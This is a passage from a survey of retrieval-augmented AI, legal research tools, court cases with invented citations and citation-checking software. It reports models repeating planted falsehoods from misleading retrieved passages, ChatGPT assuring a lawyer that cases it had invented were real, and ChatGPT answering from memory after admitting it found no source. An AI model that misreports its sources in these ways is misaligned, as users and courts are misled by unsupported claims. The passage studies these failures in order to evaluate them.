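The prompt rule worked almost perfectly when the evidence was missing, but failed on 41.6% of questions when the evidence was misleading. That failure rate ranged from 13.6% for Phi on HotpotQA to 74.3% for Llama on Natural Questions. Of the answers models gave under this rule when the evidence was misleading, 63% repeated the planted name and 3% were correct.

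In a sense, the models followed the prompt, which asked them to answer from the passages and to abstain if the information was not enough. A passage naming Anne Archer contains enough information to answer the question, but that information is wrong. A support check at the end would pass the wrong answer because the passage supports it. Catching this error requires evidence from outside the retrieved passages.

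The two gates took that evidence from the model's memory, which was a poor source. On the questions that had a misleading version, the models answered correctly from memory only 12% of the time. A gate can therefore reject a correct answer taken from a good passage because the model confidently remembers a wrong one, which probably explains much of the lost coverage. On HotpotQA, Phi declined to answer from memory 95% of the time, so the gates usually had nothing to compare and did barely better than the prompt rule. The contradiction check also let an answer through when the model's memory matched the planted falsehood.

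The prompt rule also suppressed nearly as many right answers as wrong ones. Telling models to abstain reduced the share of supportive versions they answered by 12.4 percentage points. Of the answers that turned into abstentions, 54.2% had been wrong and 45.8% had been right.

These small models can't be fairly compared with the much larger ones that Joren and colleagues tested. In Setiawan's missing-evidence version, the passages never contained the answer, while Joren and colleagues' insufficient passages often contained part of it. Setiawan's models also had to choose between answering and abstaining every time. Either difference could explain why the small models appeared to abstain more reliably when evidence was missing.

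Setiawan did not test frontier models, and the edited passages may be easier or harder to detect than falsehoods in real search results. In a hand-check of 200 edits, 13% were visibly broken (for instance, the replacement did not fit the sentence), which probably helped the models.

*Commit or Abstain?* (Demir, October 2026) tests newer models on a similar problem using CaseHOLD, a benchmark built from US court opinions. Each item is a passage in which a court cites an earlier case, with the description of that case's holding (what the court decided) removed. The model must pick the missing holding from five similar candidates. Demir added a sixth option to every item, stating that none of the listed holdings fits, and replaced the correct holding with a similar one from another case in 1,670 of the 5,314 items.

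This test has no search step, but it reproduces the input a model gets when a search misses the right case and returns several near matches. Six text-generating models picked one of the wrong holdings in 37.8% (Gemini 3.8 Flash) to 85.6% (GPT-4o-mini, the oldest) of the altered items. An explicit option to decline therefore did not reliably prevent wrong answers when every other option looked like an answer. Demir ran the models at their lowest reasoning settings and chose mostly inexpensive ones, so the strongest current models might do better.

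Demir also tested four "decision models", which return a probability for each option instead of writing text. The most cautious, Jev, picked a wrong holding in 30.1% of the altered items. It also declined 26.2% of the items that had a correct answer, while every text-generating model declined fewer than 8% of them. A gate that accepted the best text-generating model's answer only when a decision model agreed, and sent the rest to a person for review, cut that model's wrong citations by half.

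### The Stanford test of legal research tools

Lawyers have used commercial RAG tools since 2023, and vendors have made strong claims about retrieval. Casetext, now part of Thomson Reuters, said controls required its assistant to answer only from reliable sources "or not to answer at all", which describes a hard gate. LexisNexis promised "100% hallucination-free linked legal citations". Magesh and colleagues, from Stanford and Yale, tested such claims in a study released as a preprint in May 2024 and published in a journal in 2025.

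The researchers wrote or collected 202 questions and registered them publicly before the test, so that they could not choose questions based on which ones the tools got wrong.

| Type | Questions | Example |
|---|---|---|
| General legal research | 80 | Practice questions for the bar exam |
| Specific to a place or time | 70 | Must employers in the Sixth Circuit accommodate a disability that makes commuting difficult? |
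| False premise | 22 | A request for a case holding that a pedestrian can steal sunlight from solar panels |
| Factual recall | 30 | Who wrote a particular opinion? |

The researchers pasted each question by hand into LexisNexis's Lexis+ AI and two Thomson Reuters products, Ask Practical Law AI and Westlaw's AI-Assisted Research. They slightly reworded a few questions to get an answer with factual content, and report that leaving those questions out makes little difference to the results. For comparison, they put the questions to GPT-4 without any documents.

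The prompt for GPT-4 included the instruction "Do not hedge unless absolutely necessary". This discouraged abstention, so the comparison with GPT-4 does not isolate the effect of retrieval.

People with legal training graded the answers in two stages. They first marked each answer as correct, incorrect or a refusal, counting irrelevant answers as refusals. They then examined what each correct answer cited. For example, if a tool is asked whether the US Constitution protects a right to same-sex marriage, a "yes" that cites *Obergefell v. Hodges*, the case that established the right, is grounded. A "yes" that cites *Miranda v. Arizona*, a case about police questioning, is misgrounded, and one that cites nothing is ungrounded.

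These grades combine into three outcomes:

- Accurate: correct and grounded.
- Hallucinated: incorrect or misgrounded.
- Incomplete: a refusal or ungrounded.

To check the grading, another person scored 48 of the responses without seeing the original grades, and agreed on the outcome for 85.4% of them.

| Tool | Accurate | Hallucinated | Incomplete |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lexis+ AI | 65% | 17% | 18% |
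| Westlaw AI-Assisted Research | 42% | 33% | 25% |
| Ask Practical Law AI | 20% | 17% | 62% |

All three retrieval tools hallucinated less often than GPT-4, which is consistent with the claim that retrieval helps, but they did still hallucinate. GPT-4 also answered more questions than the two Thomson Reuters tools. When Magesh and colleagues counted only the questions each system answered, those two tools were not significantly more reliable than GPT-4.

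Ask Practical Law AI comes closest to a system that declines when its documents lack the answer. It searches only a library of practical guides written by Thomson Reuters' own lawyers, not cases and statutes, and Magesh and colleagues attribute its many incomplete answers to that limit. Although it declined often, it still answered many questions wrongly. Excluding incomplete answers, roughly 45% of its responses were hallucinated, about the same as for Westlaw's tool and more than twice the 21% for Lexis+ AI.

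The "incomplete" figures combine refusals, off-topic answers, and correct answers that lack a citation, so they are not abstention rates. For false-premise questions, the graders counted a refusal as correct if it mentioned that the tool had found no relevant sources. The study therefore counts some honest abstentions as "accurate" and others as "incomplete", and it does not report how many there were.

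Answer length probably also affected the results. Westlaw's answers averaged 350 words, against 219 for Lexis+ AI and 175 for Ask Practical Law AI. The graders marked a whole answer as hallucinated if it contained one false claim, which put longer answers at a disadvantage.

### A real case that held the opposite

One of Westlaw's answers wrongly said that *Robers v. United States*, a 2014 Supreme Court case about repaying lenders after loan fraud, had established that a lender's receipt of the collateral for a fraudulent loan counts as the return of "any part" of the loan money. The Court held the opposite, reading the phrase as referring to the property the banks had lost, which was the money and not the collateral.

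An existence check would pass this citation, because the case is real and deals with the right question. A support check would require reading the opinion and working out what the Court decided. That can be hard even with the text at hand, because an opinion also describes arguments the court rejects. In another answer, Westlaw's tool reported that a federal appeals court had found a statute unconstitutional, when the court had rejected the defendant's argument that it was.

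Lexis+ AI gave a clearer example of failing to decline. When asked for notable opinions by Judge Luther A. Wilgarten, who is fictional, it offered *Luther v. Locke*, a real case decided by another judge. No document could have answered the question, but the search still returned its closest match. Magesh and colleagues think the case matched because the plaintiff's name was William Luther and the short court order uses the word "judge" nine times.

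Westlaw marks cases with a red flag when they are no longer good law on at least one point. In the answers the researchers graded, its AI tool never cited a red-flagged case, but it sometimes repeated a legal rule from one without a citation. The researchers suspect that the tool adds citations after writing the text and suppresses those to flagged cases. If so, this filter leaves the claim in place but removes the reader's easiest way to discover that it is out of date.

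Magesh and colleagues looked for the causes of each hallucinated answer by comparing it with the documents the tool had retrieved. An answer could have more than one cause. Poor retrieval contributed to 47% of the hallucinations from Lexis+ AI but only 20% of those from Westlaw. Reasoning errors contributed to 61% of Westlaw's hallucinations, often because the model misread documents that looked relevant. Better search would therefore have helped Lexis+ AI more than Westlaw.

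### The vendors' objections

The first version of the study, in May 2024, tested Thomson Reuters' Ask Practical Law AI but not Westlaw's AI-Assisted Research. The company objected that Ask Practical Law AI was not meant for researching primary law. LawSites' *Stanford Will Augment Its Study Finding That AI Legal Research Tools Hallucinate* (2024) reported that the study also quoted a Thomson Reuters executive's claim that RAG reduces hallucinations "to nearly zero" but did not say he was talking about the Westlaw product. Daniel Ho, who co-wrote the study, replied that Thomson Reuters had refused three requests for access to that product.

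The objection was fair. Thomson Reuters then granted access, and within weeks the researchers ran the same questions on the Westlaw tool. It was accurate about twice as often as Ask Practical Law AI, but it also hallucinated about twice as often.

In its reply to the updated study, Thomson Reuters reported that the Westlaw tool was about 90% accurate in internal tests on the questions customers ask. Two lawyers graded each answer, and a more senior lawyer settled disagreements. Mike Dahn, who wrote the reply, suggested that the researchers had included types of question that customers rarely or never ask, but he did not say which types.

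Unusual questions can explain only part of the gap. The questions most likely to count as unusual are the false-premise and factual-recall ones, which make up 52 of the 202. Westlaw's tool gave accurate answers to about 85 questions. Even if all 85 were among the other 150, its accuracy on those would be only 57%. To reach 90% in its own tests, Thomson Reuters must also have used easier questions of the ordinary types or graded more leniently. Nobody outside the company can tell which, because it did not publish the data.

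Magesh and colleagues acknowledge that their questions were deliberately difficult and that their percentages do not estimate how often lawyers encounter hallucinations in daily work. Only the vendors know what lawyers typically ask. The study was meant to test whether RAG had solved the problem, as the marketing claimed, and a set of difficult but realistic questions is enough to test that.

LexisNexis objected mainly to the definition of hallucination. Its chief product officer, Jeff Pfeifer, told LawSites that the researchers defined the term more broadly than the company did. In its own statement, *Stanford Study Finds Lexis+ AI Provides Accurate Responses*, LexisNexis promises "not perfection" but linked citations free of hallucination, meaning that each one leads to a real document. This promise covers only whether the cited document exists, so the *Luther v. Locke* answer would satisfy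 it. As Magesh and colleagues point out, so would a tool that linked to *Brown v. Board of Education* in response to every question.

Pfeifer also said that when Lexis+ AI cannot match a citation to its database, it shows the citation without a link and tells users what a missing link means. This is more open than silently removing the citation, but the check is advisory, not a gate, because the unverified citation still reaches the lawyer.

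### Tests since 2024

The percentages in the Stanford study describe products as they were in spring 2024. LexisNexis released a new version of Lexis+ AI in late April 2024, after the researchers had finished testing the old one. LLRX's *“Hallucinations” by West & Lexis AI?* (2026) adds that LexisNexis launched its Protégé assistant in January 2025 and Thomson Reuters launched a new CoCounsel in August 2025. The problem has not disappeared. In April 2026, a federal appeals court found that a lawyer's briefs, prepared with CoCounsel, attributed false quotations to real authorities, although one case cannot show how often this happens.

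*VLAIR* (2025), an independent comparison by the benchmarking company Vals AI, tested newer tools on 200 questions from law firms. It covered three specialist products, Alexi, Counsel Stack and Midpage, and ChatGPT with web search. Lawyers and law librarians graded the answers without knowing which product had written them. When the products gave a response, they scored between 78% and 81% for accuracy, with ChatGPT at 80%. The specialist tools scored an average of six points higher than ChatGPT on the quality of their sources.

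These scores can't be compared directly with the Stanford results, because the questions and grading were different. The results also don't include LexisNexis or Thomson Reuters. Vals AI let vendors withdraw before publication, and it reports that the vendors who had signed up for legal research in its earlier study chose not to take part in this one. The published results may therefore favor products whose makers expected to do well.

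Vals AI also counted how often a product acknowledged that it could not find the right documents. Alexi did so twice, and Midpage and ChatGPT eight times each, which is at most 4% of the questions for any product. ChatGPT often reported that it could not find a particular judgment or law but then answered from memory anyway, giving the reader an unsupported claim. The graders sometimes gave partial credit for such answers. Because every question had a known answer, the test does not show what the products do when no answer exists.

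*Benchmarking Legal RAG* (Afane, Hariri and colleagues, 2026) tested the two market leaders and included questions on which the documents are silent. Its 1,647 yes-or-no questions ask whether a given US state has a particular rule in its unemployment insurance law. When the state has no such rule, a tool has to recognize that nothing in the statutes supports a yes. The answer key came from a survey that government lawyers compile by hand.

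| Tool | Accuracy | Share of "yes" answers that were right | Share of existing rules found |
|---|---|---|---|
| Westlaw AI | 58% | 50% | 91% |
| Lexis+ AI | 64% | 69% | 29% |
| STARA | 83% | 76% | 87% |

STARA is a research tool from the same Stanford group, which gives the group an interest in the result. The researchers also rechecked STARA's apparent errors against the statutes and found that the government survey had missed many rules, which raised STARA's accuracy to 92%. They did not recheck the commercial tools this way, so those may also have been right more often than the table shows. Westlaw's tool accepts only 300 characters of input, so the researchers had to cut most of the background they gave the others. The commercial tools in this test are the companies' products for comparing the law across states, not the chat products from the 2024 study.

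Even so, the two commercial tools made opposite kinds of errors. Westlaw's tool reported 596 rules that the answer key did not contain. When asked which states may deduct food stamp debts from unemployment benefits, it included Alaska and cited unrelated sections of the law. Lexis+ AI correctly omitted Alaska but also omitted Alabama, which has such a rule. It found fewer than a third of the rules in the answer key, so a state's absence from its list could mean either that the state has no such rule or that the tool missed it.

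## What do court cases with invented authorities show about checking?

Lawyers had a duty to check their sources long before they had AI tools. In US courts, a lawyer who signs a brief certifies that its legal arguments rest on existing law, as far as the lawyer can tell after a reasonable inquiry. Staff often check the citations first, the other side has a reason to look for mistakes, and the judge may read the cited cases. When invented authorities (cases or statutes cited to support an argument) get through, judges often order the lawyers to explain how it happened, so the resulting court orders are a good record of which checks failed.

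Court cases with invented authorities can show which check would have stopped each kind of error, but not how often checking works, because they cover only failures that somebody eventually caught.

| Case | What was false | Who should have checked | What would have caught it |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Mata v. Avianca* (2023) | Entire court decisions | The lawyers, one of whom asked ChatGPT | Looking up the citations |
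| *United States v. Farris* (2026) | Quotations from real authorities, and arguments built on them | The lawyer, who left it to staff | Searching the sources for the quotations; reading them |
| *Withers v. City of Aberdeen* (2026) | Citations in both sides' briefs | Two lawyers on each side | Looking up the citations, if the cases did not exist |
| *Leiske v. Kidd* (2026) | Quotations and accounts of what courts had decided | A junior lawyer, a paralegal and the lawyer who signed | Searching for the quotations; reading the cases |

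### A chatbot that vouched for its own cases

*Mata* is the best-known example. *How to Check AI's Legal Work Against Real Court Records* (Hicks, 2026) recounts how Judge P. Kevin Castel in Manhattan sanctioned two lawyers in 2023 whose brief relied on cases that ChatGPT had made up. One of the lawyers had asked ChatGPT whether a case was real, and it replied that it was. That answer could not verify the case because it came from the same model that had invented it.

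The court then ordered the lawyers to produce copies of the decisions, and they filed texts that ChatGPT had also written. Asking for copies is therefore a weak test of whether a decision exists if the copies can come from the system that may have invented it. The checker has to get the document from an independent source.

Anyone can now check citations for free. Free Law Project, the nonprofit where Hicks works, runs CourtListener, a public collection of court records. Its lookup page takes a citation and opens the matching case. A version for software developers, launched in 2024, checks every citation in a brief against more than 18 million and flags those it cannot find. Either would have exposed the invented cases in *Mata* within minutes. No collection is complete, so a missing match does not prove that a case is invented, but it lets the lawyer see which citations to investigate.

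An ordinary text search is less safe than a citation lookup because judges who punish lawyers for fake citations often reproduce them in their decisions. A search for an invented case can therefore return a real court document that mentions it. A lookup avoids this problem by matching the citation to the case it names. UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026) describes a notice that Lexis was adding to such decisions to warn users that the decisions contain citations nobody could verify.

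### Real authorities, false quotations

The brief in *Farris*, the CoCounsel case from April 2026, would have passed any such lookup because the authorities it cited were real. But the Sixth Circuit, a federal appeals court, found that the brief attributed false quotations to them and made misleading legal arguments. According to the passages reproduced by LLRX, the lawyer had relied on staff to supervise the AI's work. The court held that this fell short of his duties and that citing real authorities did not excuse him.

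Searching the cited opinions for the quoted words would have exposed the false quotations, but catching the misleading arguments required checking whether the opinions supported them, which a hurried reader can get wrong. Advocate's *How AI introduces errors into your documents* warns that a real case cited for the wrong point will pass KeyCite, Westlaw's tool for checking a case's current status. It also warns that a quick skim may even seem to confirm the citation, because the case often concerns a related area of law.

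Errors of this kind may be replacing invented cases. According to *A Ceaseless Struggle* (Calvert, 2026), the Fifth Circuit, another federal appeals court, observed in February 2026 that the problem is now often false quotations or false statements of law. If so, even a perfect lookup will catch a shrinking share of the errors.

### More signatures, no more reading

*Withers* began as a dispute over whether the City of Aberdeen, Mississippi, had underpaid a lawyer for his work on another case. Filings from both sides contained false citations. In June 2026, Judge Sharion Aycock removed all four lawyers from the case. She blamed their practice of "blindly relying on technology" (*AI Hallucinations Prompt Mississippi Judge to Boot All Lawyers From Case*, Mississippi Free Press, 2026). She also barred two of them from practicing in her district for two years and imposed fines totaling $8,000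 (*Judge Boots 4 Lawyers From Case After Both Sides Caught Misusing AI*, Mealey's, 2026).

Two lawyers had signed for each side, so every brief nominally had a second reader. 404 Media's *Judge Learns Lawyers on Both Sides of Case Used AI* quotes Aycock calling the case a prime example of the risk of "serving as a rubber-stamp". If a careful reader misses one false citation in five, two people who read independently will both miss only about one in 25. But if the second signs because the first already has, the pair still misses one in five. The same problem arises when a model judge sees the first model's reasoning and tends to accept it.

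The opponent is a more independent check, and the opposing side exposed the problems in *Mata* and *Leiske*. But an opponent may report only some of the errors. In a 2025 dispute between Lifetime Well and IBSpot.com, the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Pennsylvania found eight faulty uses of authority in IBSpot.com's motion. Some of the cited cases did not support the point, some came from the wrong jurisdiction, and some quotations were inaccurate. Lifetime Well's reply flagged one quotation that did not exist. Its lawyers may have noticed more errors and left them out to save space, since they only had to defeat the motion.

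### Removing the quotation marks

*Leiske v. Kidd* shows what can happen after a check succeeds. The case, in Delaware's Court of Chancery, was about advance payment of legal fees. In January 2026 the plaintiffs filed a brief that their lawyer, Richard Rollo, had revised with an AI tool. Five days later the defendants told the court that the brief contained invented citations, quotations and legal principles.

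Rollo filed a corrected brief the next day. The judge, Lori Will, described the correction in a July order, *Kevin Leiske et al. v. Robert Gregory Kidd et al.* (Will, 2026). Rollo had removed the quotation marks around the false statements of law but kept the statements. For example, the corrected brief still cited a 2002 decision, *Perconti v. Thornton Oil Corp.*, for the principle that people who manage an entity on others' behalf almost always have a financial stake aligned with it. Will found no such principle in *Perconti*, which concerned the use of company money for personal benefit.

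Anyone who quotes a court claims both that the court wrote those exact words and that it took that position. The defendants disproved the first claim when they objected to the invented quotations. Deleting the quotation marks withdrew that claim but kept the second, so the correction answered the objection without making the brief any more accurate.

An automated gate could easily miss a false statement in the same way. A gate that searches for every quotation in the cited opinion would reject the first version of the *Perconti* sentence, because the quoted words are not there, but pass the second, because it contains no quotation. A gate that only checks whether the case exists would pass both versions, since *Perconti* is a real case. The quotation gate's records would show an error found and fixed, but the false statement would now be harder to find, because a reader could no longer search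 for its exact words.

To repair the claim, Rollo would have had to read the opinion, then describe it correctly, cite another case that supported the point, or drop the point. A gate could enforce this by treating a failed quotation as a failed claim and checking that any replacement is supported, so that rewording alone would not be enough to pass.

The next day, Rollo instead insisted that the authorities were real and supported the arguments. He also complained that the defendants should have discussed the errors with him before telling the court. Will replied that there is nothing to negotiate when a lawyer submits false citations.

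The failure happened despite Rollo's experience with AI. Brinsa (2026) reports in *Fake Law Doesn't Need a Fake Case* that Rollo chaired his firm's AI subcommittee and was leading a trial of Perplexity Enterprise, the search tool he used on the brief. He gave the citation check to a junior lawyer and a paralegal and did not verify the authorities himself before filing. The firm's policy required an experienced lawyer to review AI output, and more than 200 employees had completed its training. In November 2026, Will ordered Rollo to pay $2,500 but did not penalize the firm because of those safeguards. However, the policy worked like a rule in a prompt, since nothing stopped the brief from being filed unchecked.

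Other lawyers have responded to being caught with new falsehoods, so telling someone that a claim has failed does not ensure an honest account of why. *Beyond the Mirage*, from the New York State Bar Association, describes a New York foreclosure appeal in which the first brief cited six nonexistent cases. After the other side pointed this out, the lawyer called them citation or formatting errors and cited more fake cases. In the reply brief, the lawyer admitted "a serious error" but cited still more, for a total of 23. Brinsa also describes a federal prosecutor who blamed invented quotations on a draft filed by mistake and did not disclose that they came from an AI tool. The Justice Department's misconduct office found that he had knowingly violated his duty of candor.

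Judges can withhold the claim themselves. In *State v. Smith*, decided in December 2026, the Nebraska Supreme Court found two fictitious cases in a criminal appeal brief. It removed the citations and the arguments that depended on them, according to Newsroom America's *THE CAT ANOMALY #22* (2026). This avoids the problem in *Leiske*, where the argument remained after its support was gone.

### Why the case count gives no rate

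Damien Charlotin, a researcher at the French business school HEC Paris, keeps the most widely cited count of court cases with invented authorities. He began collecting them in April 2025 and had found 2,334 worldwide by late November 2026, according to *Meet the researcher tracking hallucinations in legal filings* (Robert, 2026). Hicks adds that most involve people representing themselves, while more than 800 involve licensed lawyers.

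Charlotin's database, *AI Hallucination Cases*, can't show how often AI-assisted filings contain invented material, because it gives neither the total number of AI-assisted filings nor the number that contain such material. It covers decisions in which a court found or implied that someone relied on hallucinated material, plus some in which AI use was alleged but not confirmed. An error is therefore counted only if somebody notices it, a court discusses it, and Charlotin finds the decision. Coverage is best for the United States, where court records are easier to obtain.

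Nobody knows how many filings involve AI, so the rate of hallucinations among them can't be calculated reliably. Clio, which sells software to law firms, used all US cases instead in its guide *AI Hallucinations in Legal Filings*. It divided roughly 40 million cases filed since January 2023 by about 955 American incidents, which gave one documented hallucination per 41,000 cases. Clio acknowledges that the true rate is almost certainly higher because some errors go unnoticed.

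The larger problem is that many of those 40 million cases presumably had no AI-assisted brief. Nobody can check what share did, but if it were only one in a hundred, the same incidents would amount to one per 410 AI-assisted cases, a rate a hundred times higher than the one for all cases.

It is also difficult to decide which errors came from AI. In *State v. Smith*, the lawyer admitted that the cases did not exist but denied using AI to write that part of the brief, and the court did not determine where they came from. Another tracker, run by Axis Intelligence, nevertheless listed generative AI as the system involved, according to Newsroom America. A British count by the barrister Matthew Lee, which reached 100 in October 2026, also combines suspected and confirmed cases (Lee (2026), *100 UK AI Hallucination Cases & Fake Citations Tracker*).

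Charlotin's quarterly case counts have been falling. He logged 462 cases in the first quarter of 2026, 435 in the second and 376 in the third. The fourth quarter was still incomplete when Robert reported the figures, with 117 cases so far. Charlotin largely credits better models and tools. That is plausible, but the count would also fall if errors became harder to notice, and the Fifth Circuit's remark about false quotations and statements of law suggests they might. The counts for recent quarters may also grow as more decisions come to light.

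### What courts now require

Courts have mostly responded by asking filers to certify that they checked. From January 1, 2027, the Tenth Circuit, the federal appeals court in Denver, will require lawyers and people representing themselves to certify that a human verified all cited authorities and quotations. Henderson (2026), in *10th Circuit addresses AI hallucinations with new human fact-check rule*, describes this as the first time a federal appeals court has required human review of AI-assisted filings. If a filer violates the rule, the court can strike the document, treat the affected issue as waived, dismiss the appeal or impose financial penalties.

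Other requirements differ in whom they cover and what they ask:

- Florida's supreme court amended its rules in May 2026 so that lawyers must certify that the authorities they cite exist and are accurate, according to Mills (2026), in *AI Regulation Hits Fake Citations Under Florida Rule 2.515*.
- Connecticut's state courts require filers to verify AI-generated citations, legal authorities and evidence independently, and threaten sanctions that could end a case, as reported in Law360's *Connecticut Courts Require Verification Of AI Output In Filings*.
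- A federal judge in Colorado wants a certificate with every filing, whether or not anyone used AI. Under the U.S. District Court for the District of Colorado's *Standing Order Regarding AI Certification*, everyone who helped draft an AI-assisted filing must certify that a human reviewed the AI's text and that the cited cases are real.
- A federal judge in Oklahoma also requires filers to name the AI tool, as set out by Palk, in *Disclosure and Certification Requirements*.

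Judges and lawyers disagree about whether such certificates add anything. The Fifth Circuit proposed one in 2023 and received thirteen comments, many arguing that lawyers already had to submit accurate information. The court dropped the proposal and posted a reminder instead (Fifth Circuit, 2026). The Tenth Circuit could also punish misuse without a new rule. In December 2025 it ruled against a litigant who had misused generative AI, and said it would alternatively dismiss the appeal as a sanction (Tenth Circuit, 2025).

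A certificate may still help by reminding people of a duty they might forget, and it makes ignorance a poor excuse. But it is only as reliable as the person who signs it. In another Delaware case, *An v. Archblock*, a man representing himself admitted using AI but insisted that he had confirmed every citation. The law firm Morris James (2025) notes in its summary that this was untrue. He could have signed a false certificate just as easily.

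The threat of sanctions matters more if detection is likely. In the scoring rule from Kalai and colleagues, a sanction raises $\lambda$, the cost of a wrong answer. But a lawyer pays that cost only if somebody notices. If the chance of detection is $d$, and an undetected fake neither helps nor hurts, filing an unchecked citation pays when the lawyer's confidence in it exceeds

$$\frac{d\lambda}{1+d\lambda}.$$

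With $\lambda = 9$ and certain detection, the lawyer should be at least 90% confident that an authority is real before citing it. If only one fake in ten is detected, the threshold drops to 47%. In practice it may be lower still, since an undetected fake can help win the case.

Courts would be more likely to detect invented citations if they checked them automatically at filing. Their software could look up each citation in a database like CourtListener's and return the brief if any had no match, which would make the existence check a hard gate. The certification rules rely on the filer's word instead. This check would have stopped the brief in *Mata*, but not the one in *Farris* or the corrected *Perconti* passage in *Leiske*. It would also need a way to handle real cases missing from the database, or it would reject sound briefs.

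Courts could also require a link to each authority in an independent database. This requirement would be harder to satisfy with invented text than the order for copies in *Mata*, and a judge could open each case immediately but would still have to read it.

None of the figures from courts or trackers isolates the effect of a verification requirement. The Tenth Circuit's rule has not taken effect, and the fall in Charlotin's count coincided with improvements in the models. The federal court for eastern Texas provides only weak evidence. Its rule originally covered people representing themselves, and the court extended it to lawyers from December 2025 after seeing more filings with unverified AI material, according to Snell & Wilmer's *The Eastern District of Texas Announces Planned Amendment to AI-Related Local Rule*. The old rule evidently did not solve the problem, but without knowing who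 made those filings, we cannot tell whether it reduced them among the people it covered.

A proper test would draw random samples of briefs from courts with and without a requirement, before and after it took effect, and check every citation, whether or not anyone had complained. It would have to check that each cited authority exists, is quoted accurately, and supports the point it is cited for. Otherwise, a rule that led lawyers to replace invented cases with misdescribed real ones would look like a success.

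## What do citation checkers catch, and what gets past them?

Software can do much of the checking that the lawyers in *Mata* and *Leiske* skipped. Citation checkers can catch most citations to sources that don't exist, though they often flag real ones too. They are less reliable at spotting a real source that doesn't support the claim it's cited for, which is now the more common error among AI systems that can search.

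### How a checker works

A full check has five steps.

1. Parsing: software finds each reference and splits it into title, authors, year, venue and any identifier, such as a DOI.
2. Lookup: it searches for the title or identifier in one or more indexes of published work.
3. Comparison: it compares the details with those of the closest match.
4. Fetching: it downloads the cited text.
5. Judging: a person or a model judge decides whether the text supports the claim.

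Many tools stop after step 3. *CheckIfExist* (2026) describes a typical one, which searches three large indexes (Crossref, Semantic Scholar and OpenAlex) and returns a result within seconds.

Parsing and lookup both produce false alarms. Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *LLM hallucinations in the wild*, looked up the titles of 111 million references from 2.5 million papers. On the first pass, 4.9% had no match. Hand-checking showed that the title had usually been misread or the reference wasn't to an academic work. Removing the non-academic references cut the unmatched share to 2.33%, and correcting the titles cut it to 1.54%. The researchers then searched Google Scholar for the rest, but some real works still had no match because the main indexes don't list them.

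Because a failed match is weak evidence of fabrication, Zhao and colleagues did not label individual references as fake. They measured the share of unmatched references before ChatGPT's release and attributed only the later increase to AI. By August 2025 the increase was 0.39% of references on arXiv, a server where researchers post papers before peer review. This method can estimate a rate but can't identify which references are invented, as a gate would need to. At arXiv's rate, more than nine in ten of the references rejected by a gate for failing to match on the first pass would not be invented.

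*Testing Our Foundations* (2026), a study of computing education papers, treated a failed match only as a reason to look further. Reviewers called a reference hallucinated only after repeatedly searching databases, publishers' pages and the web, and only if it contained demonstrably false details. This standard is sensible for accusing an author, but it takes too much labor for a gate that runs on every draft.

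A lookup can also fail for technical reasons. *OpenBioRQ* (Jeong, 2026), a test of AI agents on unsolved biomedical questions, at first overcounted invented citations more than tenfold. The software sent so many requests that the databases temporarily began refusing them, and it recorded each refusal as a missing record. The corrected version distinguishes "not found" from "could not check", much as Bhardwaj and colleagues' gate has a separate verdict for incapacity.

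Indexes contain errors, so a lookup can accept a fake citation. *HalluCitation Matters* (2026) found a Google Scholar entry for a conference paper that does not exist. Zhao, Wang and colleagues accepted a title if Google Scholar showed several papers citing it, so a fake copied by enough authors could pass. Naboulsi's hand-check also found fakes that a database lookup had accepted.

The comparison step involves a choice between strict and lenient matching. Shi, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *CiteAudit*, a test set and checker for academic references, define a strict rule. Let $m_k$ be a detail as cited and $\hat{m}_k$ the same detail in the official record, for title, authors, identifier, venue and year. The score is

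$$S_c = \prod_k \mathbb{1}\left[m_k \text{ is consistent with } \hat{m}_k\right].$$

Each factor is 1 for a match and 0 for a mismatch, so one mismatch makes the whole score zero. If each of the five details in a correct reference had an independent 5% chance of being wrongly marked as a mismatch, the reference would pass only 77% of the time. Shi and colleagues therefore tolerate differences in how names are written and in the dates of preprint and published versions. More lenient checks miss more errors. Zhao, Wang and colleagues checked only titles, so a reference with a real title and invented authors would pass.

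### How often existence checks are wrong

Badalova and Mayr (2026), in *Detecting Hallucinated and Suspicious Citations*, tested five checkers on 104 references they had verified by hand. Of these, 71 were sound and 33 had a problem, such as a false title, the wrong authors or a DOI that did not resolve.

| Checker | Problem references missed (of 33) | Sound references flagged (of 71) |
|---|---|---|
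| RefChecker | 1 | 36 |
| CheckIfExist | 2 | 34 |
| Hallucinator | 4 | 28 |
| HalRef | 9 | 53 |
| HalluCiteChecker | 15 | 20 |

RefChecker caught almost all of the problem references, but a gate built on it would also have blocked half of the sound ones. HalluCiteChecker raised the fewest false alarms but missed almost half of the problem references. Badalova and Mayr conclude that a person should review whatever these tools flag. Their test was small, and 26 of the 33 problem references came from one document, so the ranking could easily change with other papers.

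The *CiteAudit* test is much larger. One set has 2,500 fakes that the researchers made by altering real references, for example by changing a keyword in the title or adding an author. Another has 467 faulty references from actual manuscripts. Here, a reference to a real work counts as fake if it gets a detail wrong.

Shi and colleagues' own checker first compares a reference with those it has already verified, then searches the web, and finally scholarly databases. A reference needs to pass only one of these stages. This makes the checker less likely to reject real works that are hard to find, but it also gives fakes more chances to pass. The first stage requires only close similarity, so a slightly altered version of a verified reference might pass.

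| Checker | Altered set: fakes missed | Altered set: real flagged | Manuscripts: fakes missed | Manuscripts: real flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CiteAudit | 2.9% | 3.8% | 4.9% | 5.2% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 24.8% | 14.2% | 24.8% | 14.3% |
| GPT-5.2 | 8.6% | 0% | 21.6% | 47.7% |
| GPTZero | 27.6% | 17.4% | 27.6% | 47.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 1.0% | 93.8% | 25.3% | 26.2% |

GPT-5.2 flagged none of the real references in the altered set but nearly half of those in the manuscripts. Shi and colleagues argue that their altered references resemble natural errors because GPTZero, a commercial detector, caught the same share of both. However, GPTZero's false alarm rate rose from 17% on the altered set to 47% on the manuscripts, so results on tidy references don't reliably predict performance on messy ones. The general-purpose models also did not reliably search when told to, so telling them to check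 a reference is another prompt rule that they may not follow.

When fakes are rare, even a checker with the best of these error rates can flag more real references than fakes. *CiteAudit* caught 95.1% of fakes in manuscripts and flagged 5.2% of real references. At those rates, if 39 of 10,000 references were invented (arXiv's estimated rate), a checker would flag about 37 fakes and more than 500 real references. If 1,400 were invented, the rate for the best model in the 13-model benchmark, it would flag about 1,330 fakes and 450 real references. The checker is therefore far more useful as a gate on drafts by a model without search than on papers by people.

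### Dead links and links that never existed

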